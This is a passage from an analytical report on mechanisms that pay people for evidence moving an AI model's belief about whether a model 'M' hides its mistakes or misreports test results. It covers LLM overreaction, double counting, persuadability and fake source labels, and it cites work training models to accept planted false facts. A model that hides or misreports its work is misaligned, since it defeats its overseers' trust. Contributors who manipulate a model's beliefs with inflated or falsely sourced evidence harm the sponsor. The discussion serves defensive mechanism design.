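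There is good reason to tie payment to the change a submission causes when it is placed in the model's context. The sponsor can read the probability with and without the submission, keep everything else fixed, and attribute the difference to that submission. To do the same with retraining, the sponsor would have to train two models for every contributor, and a single extract might have no visible effect among thousands of documents. Mistakes would also be harder to undo. If a stored extract turns out to be forged, the sponsor can delete it and ask again, but a retrained model may keep giving answers based on the forgery.

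The sponsor can still occasionally retrain the model or switch to a newer one. The belief about M may then shift from 0.20 to 0.30 without any submission, so the sponsor has to publish the new starting point and pay nobody for the difference.

Another advantage of evidence in context is that the model may cite it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an unmodified Qwen3-8B accepted a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. They wanted to remove this behavior because their safety tests needed models that treat planted facts as their own knowledge. Training on documents about ten thousand false facts raised the share of answers to simple questions that used a new fact without citing the prompt from 0.09 to 0.86. A sponsor who has to explain a payment should prefer the original behavior, since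 it shows which submission the model relied on.

### What a sound updater has to do

A system that sets people's pay by its changes of belief should meet four conditions:

- It is calibrated: of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.60, about 60% turn out to be true.
- It reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence arrives in.
- A copy of evidence it has already read changes nothing.
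- Nobody can predict the direction of its next update from its current belief.

Statisticians call the last condition the martingale property, and the search of M's logs satisfied it.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If half of all claims are true, a system that assigns every claim a probability of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated, but evidence never changes its answers, so no contributor is paid.

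In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes found that the models they tested on simple synthetic data violated the martingale property. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayes' rule. The 2026 results are much better again, at least when the model is given the strength of each piece of evidence. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and gave the models the exact probability of each result for each class. Models that answered without written reasoning drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments, but recent open models were almost exact when they reasoned first. In a harder version with no closed formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal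 updater.

So if the sponsor supplies the 0.6 and the 0.1, a current model will arrive at 0.60. Models are much worse at estimating those figures from real evidence.

### The cost of overreaction

Igoe and colleagues built 96,000 test cases from published biology data. Each case states a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. Half the hypotheses are true. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The result that settles the hypothesis is hidden from the model.

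GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four. But their Brier scores were no better than those of a forecaster who always says 0.50, largely because their probabilities were too low.

The researchers also tested whether the updates were the right size. If evidence leads a model to double its odds on a hypothesis, hypotheses with evidence like that should turn out true at twice the odds of comparable ones whose evidence barely moved the model. The researchers summarised the result as a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. Every model's slope was below 1, ranging from 0.13 for an untrained Qwen3 answering without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large, to 0.89 for a version the researchers trained with a proper scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude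 Opus 5 fell in between.

The extract about M justifies multiplying the odds by 6, which takes the belief from 0.20 to 0.60. Suppose the model jumps to 0.90 instead. That multiplies the odds by 36, or 6 squared, so on the logarithmic scale the update is exactly twice too large and the slope is 0.5. If 0.60 is the correct probability, the contributor's expected gain in log score is

0.6 × ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.4 × ln(0.10/0.80) = 0.902 − 0.832 = 0.071.

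A correct update would have given 0.382. Payment by KL divergence, with no outcome, uses the model's own posterior as the weight:

0.9 × ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.80) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146.

| Size of the update, in log-odds | New belief | Expected gain in log score | Payment by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what is justified | 0.38 | 0.283 | 0.086 |
| What is justified | 0.60 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
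| Twice what is justified | 0.90 | 0.071 | 1.146 |
| Three times what is justified | 0.98 | −0.559 | 1.493 |

Under the log score, contributors want the model to react in proportion to the evidence. A contributor who knows that it overreacts has a reason to add caveats, such as that similar extracts sometimes appear even when the claim is false. If she can't prevent the overreaction, and the extract would push the model's probability above about 0.92, she does better to withhold it. Payment by KL divergence instead encourages contributors to make the model overreact. A contributor triples her pay if she moves the model to 0.90 instead of 0.60, so she will choose the most alarming extract and leave out the caveats.

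The log score also gives people a reason to correct the overreaction. Someone who brings the belief back from 0.90 to 0.60 expects to gain 0.311, exactly what the first contributor lost because of it. The sponsor ends up with the right belief at the right total price, but most of the money goes to the person who wrote the caveat and little to the person who found the extract.

The sponsor could instead shrink every update. If past claims show that the model's moves in log-odds are twice as large as they should be, halving them turns 0.90 back into 0.60. This correction requires similar claims with known answers, and it fixes only the average error. If the model's update on a document was already correct, halving it would make it too small.

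Training can help more, but forecasting accuracy is a poor guide to which trained model to use. The version with the best Brier score in the biology tests, 0.177, had an update slope of only 0.41. The training also transferred unevenly. When Igoe and colleagues trained that version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of the improvement in Brier score. It stayed fairly well calibrated but lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. A sponsor can't assume that a model trained to weigh gene experiments will weigh software logs well.

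Another approach is to train a model to imitate an ideal updater. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that learn a traveller's preferences from a few choices of flight. The version trained to copy a Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its reasonable mistakes, agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the traveller's actual choices. To train M this way, somebody would first have to work out the probability that the evidence justified at each stage and use it as M's training target.

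### Order and repetition

If the order of the evidence affects the final belief, contributors will compete over when to submit as well as what to find. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that a language model given the same observations in different orders could end up in different states, while a standard statistical method always ended up in the same one.

Igoe and colleagues measured such effects in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which the extract's sixfold change in the odds is 7.8. Their most accurate forecaster gave early evidence an advantage of about 1 deciban, enough to raise a probability from 0.60 to 0.65. They also showed models a supporting and a refuting result together and compared the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. For the untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, the discrepancy was 7.54 decibans, almost as large as the effect of the extract. Training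 with a proper score, with or without written reasoning, reduced it to less than 1 deciban. A sponsor who can't train the model could run it on several random orders of the stored evidence and average the results, though this multiplies the computation needed for every reading.

Copies are a more direct problem, since anyone can make them. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The three reports from a source had independent errors in some cases, were copies in others, and were partly related in the rest. The prompt specified which case applied, so there was always an exact answer.

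Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were nearly exact. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model running without reasoning, counted three copies as about 2.9 independent reports. If a model treated copies of M's extract that way, three of them would raise the belief from 0.20 to about 0.98 and the KL-divergence payment from 0.382 to about 1.48.

Telling a model to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies but made its answers worse when they were independent. Opus and Sol had been weighing independent reports correctly, with almost no error. When told to count each source once, they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, which raised their average squared error to 0.044, equivalent to being off by 0.21 each time. A sponsor should test such a rule on the model it uses.

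Finding out which submissions share a source is the hard part in practice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes training models to discount relayed reports, but assumes that somebody supplies the links between them. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites one experiment in which paraphrases of the same point changed a model's answer more readily than an equal number of different documents. Without clear links, two contributors who describe the same session of M in different words could both collect payment, even if neither knows about the other.

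### Updates that somebody can predict

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the martingale property into a test that needs no ground truth. It measures a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fits a straight line that uses the starting belief to predict the change. The slope of that line is the Martingale Score, and its ideal value is zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial view.

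The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, averaging 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.80 moves up by 0.06 more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.20. In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores.

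When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Debate may therefore remove some of the bias, though it had less effect on opinions and paper decisions.

A contributor could exploit a positive score by asking the model to think again without submitting any evidence. The belief about M, at 0.20, would probably drift down, and a sponsor who pays for shifts in belief would have to pay for that change too.

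But these models were mostly repeating their own views, with little new evidence to weigh. Models given outside evidence can make the opposite mistake. Agarwal and colleagues showed a model 25 facts for a hypothesis and 25 against it. The model had started with a strong belief in the hypothesis, but its stated probability fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. When the researchers combined its prior with the evidence by formula, they got 0.74.

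A sponsor can't rely on the martingale test to catch overreaction either. Suppose the model's log-odds always move twice as far as they should, so that an extract takes the belief about M to 0.90 and an empty search takes it to 0.047. The average belief after the search is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.047 = 0.218, barely different from the prior of 0.20. A belief of 0.90 implies a 55% chance that a second, independent search finds an extract, but if the correct belief is 0.60, the chance is only 40%. After the second search, the belief therefore falls to 0.78 on average. To detect overreaction, the sponsor needs to follow beliefs over several submissions and look for large moves that later evidence tends to reverse.

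### Persuasion and presentation

A model's belief can also move because of how somebody argues, or because the conversation has gone on for a long time. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them argue with another model for up to ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% after the other model tried to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. Most of the change in stated positions came early in the conversation.

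Reading without an opponent had smaller effects. After reading long texts by political thinkers and public figures, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. GPT-5 changed its position on only 1.7% when it did its own web research.

Moral and political questions often have no agreed answer, so these changes aren't necessarily errors. But a sponsor who uses one long conversation for all submissions about M can't separate the effect of the latest extract from that of everything before it. The sponsor can avoid this by starting a fresh conversation for each reading, containing only the stored evidence.

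False arguments can move models away from correct answers. In examples from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini abandoned correct answers for misinformation over several turns of persuasion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. More capable models are not always harder to persuade, though. In Geng and colleagues' debates, GPT-5 moved far more than the smaller GPT-OSS-120B, which changed its position in 24.4% of cases.

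When Slocum and colleagues had the model critically examine prompted falsehoods, it often stopped believing them. This suggests an inexpensive precaution for sponsors, who could ask the model to look for errors in a submission, or have a second model argue against it, before reading the new probability. The sponsor would have to do the same with genuine evidence to check how much of the justified change in probability remains.

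Models also weigh evidence differently from experts. In the drug experiments, the biologists who helped Igoe and colleagues ranked a result from another drug with the same mechanism above a summary of the drug's effects across the whole genome. All the models underweighted the result from the other drug, and all except the ones the researchers had trained overweighted the genome-wide summary. For M, the equivalent mistake would be to give a polished report on the model's general reliability more weight than a log of the behaviour in question. Contributors who learned of this would shift their effort from reading logs to writing reports.

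Source labels also affect a model's belief. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), every model tested preferred information with a named source to information without one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes the weight of evidence even when nothing in the conversation confirms that the source is real. It also finds that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match a wrong answer the model already found plausible. A contributor can easily add "from the developer's internal audit" to an extract, so the sponsor should remove such labels before the model reads the text and restore only those that somebody has checked.

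## Paying when the answer is eventually known

If an audit will settle the claim about M, the sponsor can wait for the result and pay contributors for moving the belief towards the truth. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which pays each contributor the change they made in the log score. In Hanson's (2007) *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, each contributor in effect pays what the previous one is owed.

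### The rule step by step

For M, with the liquidity parameter b set at $100, the rule works as follows:

1. The sponsor publishes the starting belief, 0.20.
2. A contributor, Ana, finds the extract and the belief rises to 0.60. In Hanson's version she states 0.60 herself, with no AI system in between.
3. Other contributors change the belief further, each starting from the latest figure.
4. The audit reports. If it confirms the claim, Ana receives 100 × ln(0.60/0.20) = $109.86. If it refutes the claim, she owes 100 × ln(0.80/0.40) = $69.31.

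If 0.60 is the right probability, Ana expects 0.6 × 109.86 − 0.4 × 69.31 = $38.19, which is b times the KL divergence of 0.382. What other people do afterwards doesn't affect her payment.

Suppose Ben then shows that some extracts come from a broken test, which lowers the belief to 0.45. Chloe finds several new extracts, which raise it to 0.80.

| Contributor | Belief | If the audit confirms the claim | If the audit refutes the claim |
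|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 → 0.60 | +$109.86 | −$69.31 |
| Ben | 0.60 → 0.45 | −$28.77 | +$31.85 |
| Chloe | 0.45 → 0.80 | +$57.54 | −$101.16 |
| Total | 0.20 → 0.80 | +$138.63 | −$138.63 |

The total depends only on where the belief started and where it ended. Write s(p) for the log score of a belief p once the audit has reported. The three payments add up to

b[s(0.60) − s(0.20)] + b[s(0.45) − s(0.60)] + b[s(0.80) − s(0.45)] = b[s(0.80) − s(0.20)].

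Every score in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel and only the first and last affect the total. The sponsor therefore pays for the net improvement, and a thousand contributors cost it no more than one person who made the same overall change. If the audit refutes the claim, the contributors as a group owe the sponsor money, because together they moved the belief further from the truth.

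### What the sponsor can lose

The log score is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the final belief gives probability 1 to the true answer. The most the sponsor can pay is therefore −b times the log of the probability that the true answer had at the start. With n possible answers that all start at 1/n, this comes to

−b ln(1/n) = b ln n,

the bound that Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, also give. For a yes-or-no claim that starts at 0.50, the maximum loss is $69.31. If the sponsor asked instead which of four ranges contains the share of tasks in which M hides its mistakes, the maximum would be $138.63.

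The claim about M starts at 0.20, so the sponsor could lose $160.94 if it is true but only $22.31 if it is false. The worst-case loss is larger than with an even start, but the average loss is smaller. If 0.20 is the right starting probability, the sponsor expects to pay at most 0.2 × 160.94 + 0.8 × 22.31 = $50.04, which is b times the entropy of the starting belief. Hanson shows that a sponsor minimizes this expected payment by starting from what it already believes. If the sponsor started at 0.50 out of caution, the first visitor could move the belief to 0.20 and expect to earn $19.27 for telling the sponsor something it already knew.

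With the log score, covering related claims together also costs no more than covering them separately if each starts at 50%. Ten yes-or-no claims about M have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so covering them together costs b ln 1,024, or $693, the same as ten separate claims. Contributors can then also bet on how the claims are connected, for example that M probably hides mistakes in database work if it hides them in long tasks generally. Hanson proves that when there are three or more possible outcomes, only the log score lets somebody make such a bet without changing the probability of the "if" part. The obstacle is the computation needed to track every combination, and in 2003 Hanson put the limit for exact calculation at about thirty yes-or-no claims.

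### Why b is the price of information

Before Ana searches the logs, her expected payment is b times the mutual information of 0.106, or $10.57. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove that, generally, under the log score, the expected payment for revealing something equals the information it gives about the answer beyond what is already public. So b is the price per unit of information. A bit, the amount that settles a yes-or-no question at even odds, costs ln 2 times b, or $69.31.

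The sponsor can use this to set b. If a proper search of M's logs takes $200 worth of Ana's time, she will search only if b is at least about $1,900. With b at $1,900, the sponsor expects to pay at most about $950, however many people take part, but could lose about $3,060 if the claim turns out to be true.

The payment per unit of information stays the same, but less information remains as the belief approaches certainty. Once the belief reaches 0.99, all the remaining information is worth about $5.60 at b = $100, so nobody will spend an afternoon checking whether that belief is justified. A sponsor who wants that check has to raise b or pay for it separately.

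### Deposits

If Ana loses, she owes $69.31, and the sponsor can't rely on her to pay it. Hanson therefore has each contributor start by depositing the most she could lose, which is $69.31 for Ana. If the audit confirms the claim, the sponsor returns her deposit with her winnings, $179.18 in all. Otherwise, the sponsor keeps the deposit.

Without deposits, contributors can play what Hanson calls "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt". Suppose two friends know nothing about M. One raises the belief from 0.20 to 0.99 and the other lowers it back to 0.20. The first collects $159.94 if the claim is true, and the second collects $438.20 if it is false. Either way, the loser disappears without paying. The limit on the sponsor's losses then no longer holds, because it depended on losing contributors paying part of the winnings. The same problem arises if the sponsor excuses all losses.

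However, deposits keep some people out. Ana's money stays with the sponsor until the audit, which could take months, and even if her evidence is sound, she has a 40% chance of losing it. If she has only $20, she can raise the belief no higher than 0.345 under Hanson's version, although her evidence justifies 0.60. When an AI system sets the belief, the sponsor could instead give her 29% of the gains and losses, so that $20 covers her largest possible loss. She would still have an incentive to be honest, but the payments would no longer telescope. If Ben returned the belief to 0.20 with a full stake and the claim proved false, the sponsor would owe him $69.31 and keep only $20 from Ana, even though the belief had ended where it started.

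Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, suggest giving early participants vouchers to use as deposits. If people can cash in whatever they don't stake, some will sign up just for the cash. But if the unused part expires, people with weak evidence or none will stake all of it, since they have nothing of their own to lose. For people who can afford a loss but dislike risk, Hanson mentions paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

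There is little evidence about how people behave when such a rule determines their pay. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) describes two forecasting projects that used market scoring rules, both funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. DAGGRE, which covered foreign events from 2011 to 2013, had about 300 users a month and spent $3,000 a month on them, but none of that money depended on how well they forecast. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and planned for about 3,000 unpaid users a month. Ordinary betting markets have a better record with money at stake. For example, Hewlett-Packard's internal markets beat the company's official sales forecasts in six of eight comparisons. But traders in an ordinary market win money from each other, and a sponsor's subsidy changes who has a reason to take part.

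### Paying for improvements to a whole model

A sponsor may want more than one probability. A sponsor deciding which of M's sessions to review, for instance, needs a detector that gives each session's probability of containing a hidden mistake. Abernethy and Frongillo's Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism extends the market scoring rule to this case. Participants change a whole prediction model and are rewarded for how much their change reduces its error on test data.

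They designed it as an alternative to contests like the Netflix Prize. In 2006, Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to the first team to cut its prediction error by 10%. A 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than a 10% one. Teams had good reason to keep their methods secret, and most of the losing teams' work went to waste.

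The mechanism has five steps:

1. The sponsor publishes a starting model w₀ and a loss function L, which measures how badly a model does on test data.
2. A participant proposes to replace the current model w with a new one, w′, and pays a deposit, Cost(w, w′).
3. The sponsor publishes w′ as the current model. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the market closes.
4. The sponsor reveals the test data, X.
5. Each participant receives Cost(w, w′) + L(w; X) − L(w′; X).

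A participant's profit, net of the deposit, is the reduction in test loss, L(w; X) − L(w′; X). These profits telescope too, so the sponsor pays L(w₀; X) − L(w_T; X) in total, where w_T is the final model. If the model is a single probability and L is the negative of b times the log score, this is Hanson's rule.

Suppose the sponsor starts with a detector that gives every session of M a probability of 0.50, so its average squared error is 0.25. The sponsor pays $10,000 per unit of error removed. Ana's change lowers the error to 0.20 and earns her $500. Ben's raises it to 0.21 and costs him $100. Chloe's lowers it to 0.16 and earns her $500. The sponsor pays a net $900 for a total reduction of 0.09. Because everyone can see the current detector, Chloe can build on Ana's work, and nobody has to explain how they arrived at their change.

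The mechanism needs test data that participants can't see in advance and that resemble the sessions the sponsor cares about. There must be a limit on how much the sponsor can lose, so that it can scale the payments to its budget. Participants must also be able to work out the best change they can afford. Abernethy and Frongillo show that a standard linear regression meets these conditions. If the initial model predicts zero everywhere, outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and L is α/2 times the average squared error, the sponsor can lose at most α/2. A deposit of 2α times the distance between the old and new models covers any loss by the participant.

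Such deposits can be large compared with the likely reward. If Ana changes the detector's probability by 0.1 on every session, the average squared error could in principle rise by almost 0.2, so she would have to deposit nearly $2,000 to earn a few hundred. This is an obstacle for the freelance researchers the mechanism is meant to attract.

Abernethy and Frongillo also consider what share of the benefit a sponsor should pass on to participants. Their example is a firm that pays $1 to store each bit of data and asks the public for a better compression code. If the firm pays participants the full $1 for each bit they save, its total expected cost is the same whether they improve the code or ruin it, because rewards use up any savings and forfeited deposits cover any damage. If it pays 50 cents per bit, it keeps half of any improvement and recovers half of any damage. So a sponsor who trusts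 the participants should pay a smaller share, and one who worries about bad changes should pay a larger one.

Unlike a contest leaderboard, the mechanism doesn't tell participants how they are doing before the close. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest settling part of the test set at intervals, which is possible when the loss is a sum over separate cases. They give mathematical results and report no trial with real participants.

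### Buying data the same way

In the Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism, participants have to turn what they know into a better model. *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, 2015) proposes a mechanism that lets them sell data points instead. The mechanism updates the model itself, much as the AI system does when Ana submits her extract. The sponsor's budget stays bounded, and people have reason to take part if they believe their data are representative or will improve predictions on the test set.

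In one version, a data point becomes a bet that the test case will resemble it. The payoff is highest when the two match and falls as they differ more. If Ana sold a labelled session of M on these terms, she would earn more if the audited sessions resembled hers and less if hers was unusual. This discourages people from submitting odd cases as if they were typical. It also discourages them from reporting genuine but rare faults, which the audit sample may well miss, so a sponsor looking for rare faults would have to include more of them in the test set.

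Some contributors may want to keep their data private. The usual protection is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to the published results that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was used. But the noise moves the published model away from its best setting, and the market pays anyone who moves it back, so Waggoner and colleagues' private version could lose an unlimited amount of money. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) keeps the privacy guarantee and caps the loss.

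Other designs do not use a sequence of updates. In *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), each buyer has a prediction task, such as forecasting a shop's demand from foot-traffic records, and places a private value on accuracy rather than on any particular dataset. In *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), sellers respond to a posted task with a forecast and a wager. The platform gives the buyer a combined forecast before the event and pays the sellers for their contributions afterward.

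### The same evidence earns different amounts

When contributors arrive one after another, the order affects their pay. Suppose Ana and Ben each find an extract in separate, independent searches. Ana submits first, and her extract raises the belief from 0.20 to 0.60. Ben's then raises it to 0.90. The extracts are equally strong, since each multiplies the odds by six. But if 0.90 is right, Ana expects $91.94 and Ben expects $22.63. If Ben had submitted first, these amounts would be swapped. The sponsor expects to pay $114.57 in total either way.

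Economists call two pieces of evidence informational substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and informational complements if each is worth more. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines both for a particular decision or scoring rule, by comparing how much a piece of evidence improves the expected result alone with how much it does so when added to other evidence.

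A duplicated extract is the extreme case of substitutes. If Ana and Ben hold copies of the same extract, whoever submits first expects $38.19 and the other expects nothing. Separate searches are milder substitutes. Ana's search has an expected value of $10.57 if Ben hasn't searched and $7.81 if he has. The second figure is an average over what Ben might have found. If he found an extract, the belief stands at 0.60, which leaves more uncertainty to remove, and her search is worth $13.92. If he found nothing, it is worth $6.28.

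For an example of complements, take the question of whether M misreported the result of one particular test. Ana has the test log, and Ben has M's message to the user. Suppose each is equally likely to show a pass or a fail, and M's reports are so unreliable that they are unrelated to the real results. M misreported the test exactly when the log and the message differ, so the answer is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two random bits.

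Neither the log nor the message is worth anything by itself, because with only one of them the probability that M misreported the test is still 0.50 and the expected squared error is still 1/4. With both documents, the answer is certain and the error is zero. Under the logarithmic rule with b at $100, whoever submits first receives nothing and whoever submits second receives $69.31.

### Rushing and waiting

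People who can choose when to act will take this into account. Chen and Waggoner model a market in which each trader has private evidence and may get several turns. They assume traders can infer one another's evidence from their trades. If the evidence consists of substitutes, traders in every equilibrium reveal what they know as early as it matters. If it consists of complements, they wait as long as they can. Both results require strong definitions of substitutes and complements, which cover partial and deliberately blurred disclosures as well as complete ones. If evidence doesn't meet the strong definition of substitutes, immediate disclosure by everyone is not an equilibrium for at least one order of turns.

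The reasoning is easiest to follow when Ana has a turn, then Ben, then Ana again. Ben has only one turn, so he does best to reveal everything he knows. Ana will reveal whatever she has left on her last turn. Since all the evidence comes out, their expected total payment is fixed, and Ana gains what Ben loses. If their evidence is substitutes, she minimizes Ben's expected payment by revealing hers on her first turn. If it is complements, revealing hers first would make his more valuable, so she waits until her last turn.

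For the log searches, Ana expects $10.57 if she goes first and $7.81 if she waits. For the test log and M's message, she expects nothing if she goes first and $69.31 if she waits, so if Ben can wait too, neither wants to go first.

Chen and Waggoner extend these results to the Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism, because a contest that pays for reductions in loss gives people the same strategic choices as a prediction market. The results also apply to question-and-answer forums where each person may post only once, so a limit of one submission per person stops people from correcting their earlier submissions but not from holding a submission back.

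A sponsor would like to know in advance which kind of evidence it will get, and Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues offer a useful guide for the logarithmic rule. In one of their examples, a factory has made a batch of goods from either good or poor materials, and each customer sees whether their own item breaks. The observations are connected only through the quality of the batch, and in this case immediate honesty is the only equilibrium. In the other example, each person knows their own vote in an election, and the votes together decide the result. The votes are independent of one another, and immediate honesty is not an equilibrium. If trading can go on forever, no equilibrium here reveals everything in a finite number of trades.

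Searches of M's logs resemble the batch of goods example, because M either has the habit or doesn't, and each independent search gives separate evidence of which is true. A claim that a review board will block M's release is more like the election example if each contributor knows how a different board member will vote. So the sponsor should expect contributors to disclose evidence promptly on claims like the one about M's habit, and to make a rush of changes just before the deadline on claims like the one about the board.

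### Bluffing

Chen, Reeves and colleagues (2007) distinguish two ways of profiting from a second turn. Reticence means holding back what you know. Bluffing means moving the probability the wrong way so that others make mistakes you can be paid to correct.

Suppose contributors state the probabilities themselves and Ana has found the extract. She could lower the belief from 0.20 to 0.10, as if she had found nothing. If nobody acts before her next turn, the payments for her two moves add up to $38.19, the same as she would earn for a single honest move. She can earn more by bluffing only if it misleads someone who acts between her two moves.

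Say Ben searches next, believes that Ana's search was empty and updates correctly on that assumption. If he finds nothing, he lowers the belief to 0.047. Ana works out what he found, knows that one success and one failure justify 0.40, and moves the belief there. She then expects $37.19, compared with $2.36 if she had been honest from the start, and Ben expects to lose $26.72. But if Ben finds an extract, the belief rises to 0.40, and Ana's correction to 0.90 doesn't cover the cost of her bluff. She expects to lose $6.14, when honesty would have earned her $91.94. Given her own find, Ben has a 40% chance of finding an extract, which gives these averages:

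| What Ana does with her extract | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| States 0.60 at once | $38.19 |
| Waits for Ben, then states what both results imply | $27.73 |
| Bluffs with 0.10, then corrects the belief after Ben's turn | $19.86 |

Ana expects to earn more by reporting honestly, even though Ben believes her bluff completely. This depends on the two searches being substitutes and on Ana having no stake in the outcome beyond her payment. The company that makes M might be willing to pay $36.88, the expected cost of the false move, to keep the published belief low for a week. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues report that attempts to manipulate prices succeeded in some markets where traders bet against each other and failed in others.

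### Getting complements out earlier

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues propose a discounted version of the rule, in which later changes earn less. This penalizes waiting, and they prove that the belief approaches the one justified by everybody's evidence, at a guaranteed speed that depends on the discount and on how strongly the pieces of evidence complement each other. With the test log and M's message, though, a discount gives Ana no reason to go first, because an early submission earns nothing even without the discount.

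The sponsor could also look for a different scoring rule under which people's evidence becomes substitutes, but Chen and Waggoner find that this is often impossible. For example, no rule that pays for changes in the belief can reward the log or the message on its own, because either one alone leaves the belief at 0.50. The sponsor could instead allow joint submissions, so that Ana and Ben can share the $69.31, but they would first have to find each other and agree on a split. Shapley values would split it equally, whatever order the documents arrived in.

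Complements also make it hard to know when to stop looking. Kong and Schoenebeck consider n people, none of whom expects to earn more than a small amount ε by changing the belief. If their evidence is independent given the true answer, as with the log searches, their remaining information is worth at most nε in total. With ten contributors who each expect to earn at most $1, the sponsor is missing at most $10 worth of information and can reasonably close the claim.

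With complements, a belief can stop moving before it reflects everything the contributors know. If Ana and Ben only state probabilities, each says 0.50 and they agree at once, although together they hold the complete answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. The sponsor can prevent this by asking for the actual log and message, which an AI system could compare in seconds. But the sponsor still has to give someone a reason to submit the first document.

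## Paying for evidence and reasons, not only for predictions

A sponsor who sees only Ana's and Ben's probabilities may be unable to work out what they know between them, even when both are honest. Suppose each of them searches M's logs alone, finds an extract and moves from the prior of 0.20 to 0.60. The sponsor sees two reports of 0.60 in either case, but the right belief is 0.90 if they found two separate extracts and 0.60 if they found the same one.

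### When sources overlap

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, treat each person's information as a sum of small pieces, some of which other people also hold. Write ρ for the share that any two people have in common, and suppose that everyone knows ρ but not which pieces overlap. The best way to combine t honest probabilities is then to add up the evidence behind them, in log-odds, and multiply the total by

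1 / (1 + (t − 1)ρ).

If Ana and Ben share half their information, this factor is 2/3. Each person's evidence alone multiplies the odds by 6, so together their evidence multiplies the odds by 6 to the power 4/3, or about 10.9, and the belief rises to 0.73.

That figure is a compromise. If Ana and Ben explain their numbers, anyone can count the shared half only once. The belief then becomes 0.60 if everything useful was in the shared half, and 0.90 if it was all in the halves they didn't share.

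The loss from collecting probabilities without explanations grows with the size of the crowd. When any two people share half their information, ten probabilities alone are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more people never raises that above 2. With explanations, the same ten people are worth between 2.0 and 5.5 independent ones. The lower figure applies if newcomers soon have nothing new to add, and the higher one if everybody shares the same half and the other half of each person's information is unique to them.

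Explanations add nothing if people share none of their information or all of it. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee about when a sponsor can safely close a claim assumes that people's evidence is independent given the true answer, which rules out partly shared information. People who investigate the same AI model usually read many of the same reports, so a sponsor shouldn't rely on that assumption.

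### A supervisor who ignores bare numbers

Explaining a probability takes work. Srinivasan and colleagues propose a "deliberation mechanism" that pays for it:

1. Contributors arrive one at a time and see all earlier reports, along with the current belief of a supervisor.
2. Each contributor states a probability and can add her reasons.
3. The supervisor, who has no private information, states a new belief.
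4. Once the outcome is known, the sponsor pays the supervisor for how much each of those beliefs improves on the prior's log score. It pays each contributor for the change in the supervisor's log score that followed her report.

The contributors' payment is the logarithmic market scoring rule again, applied to the supervisor's belief instead of their own.

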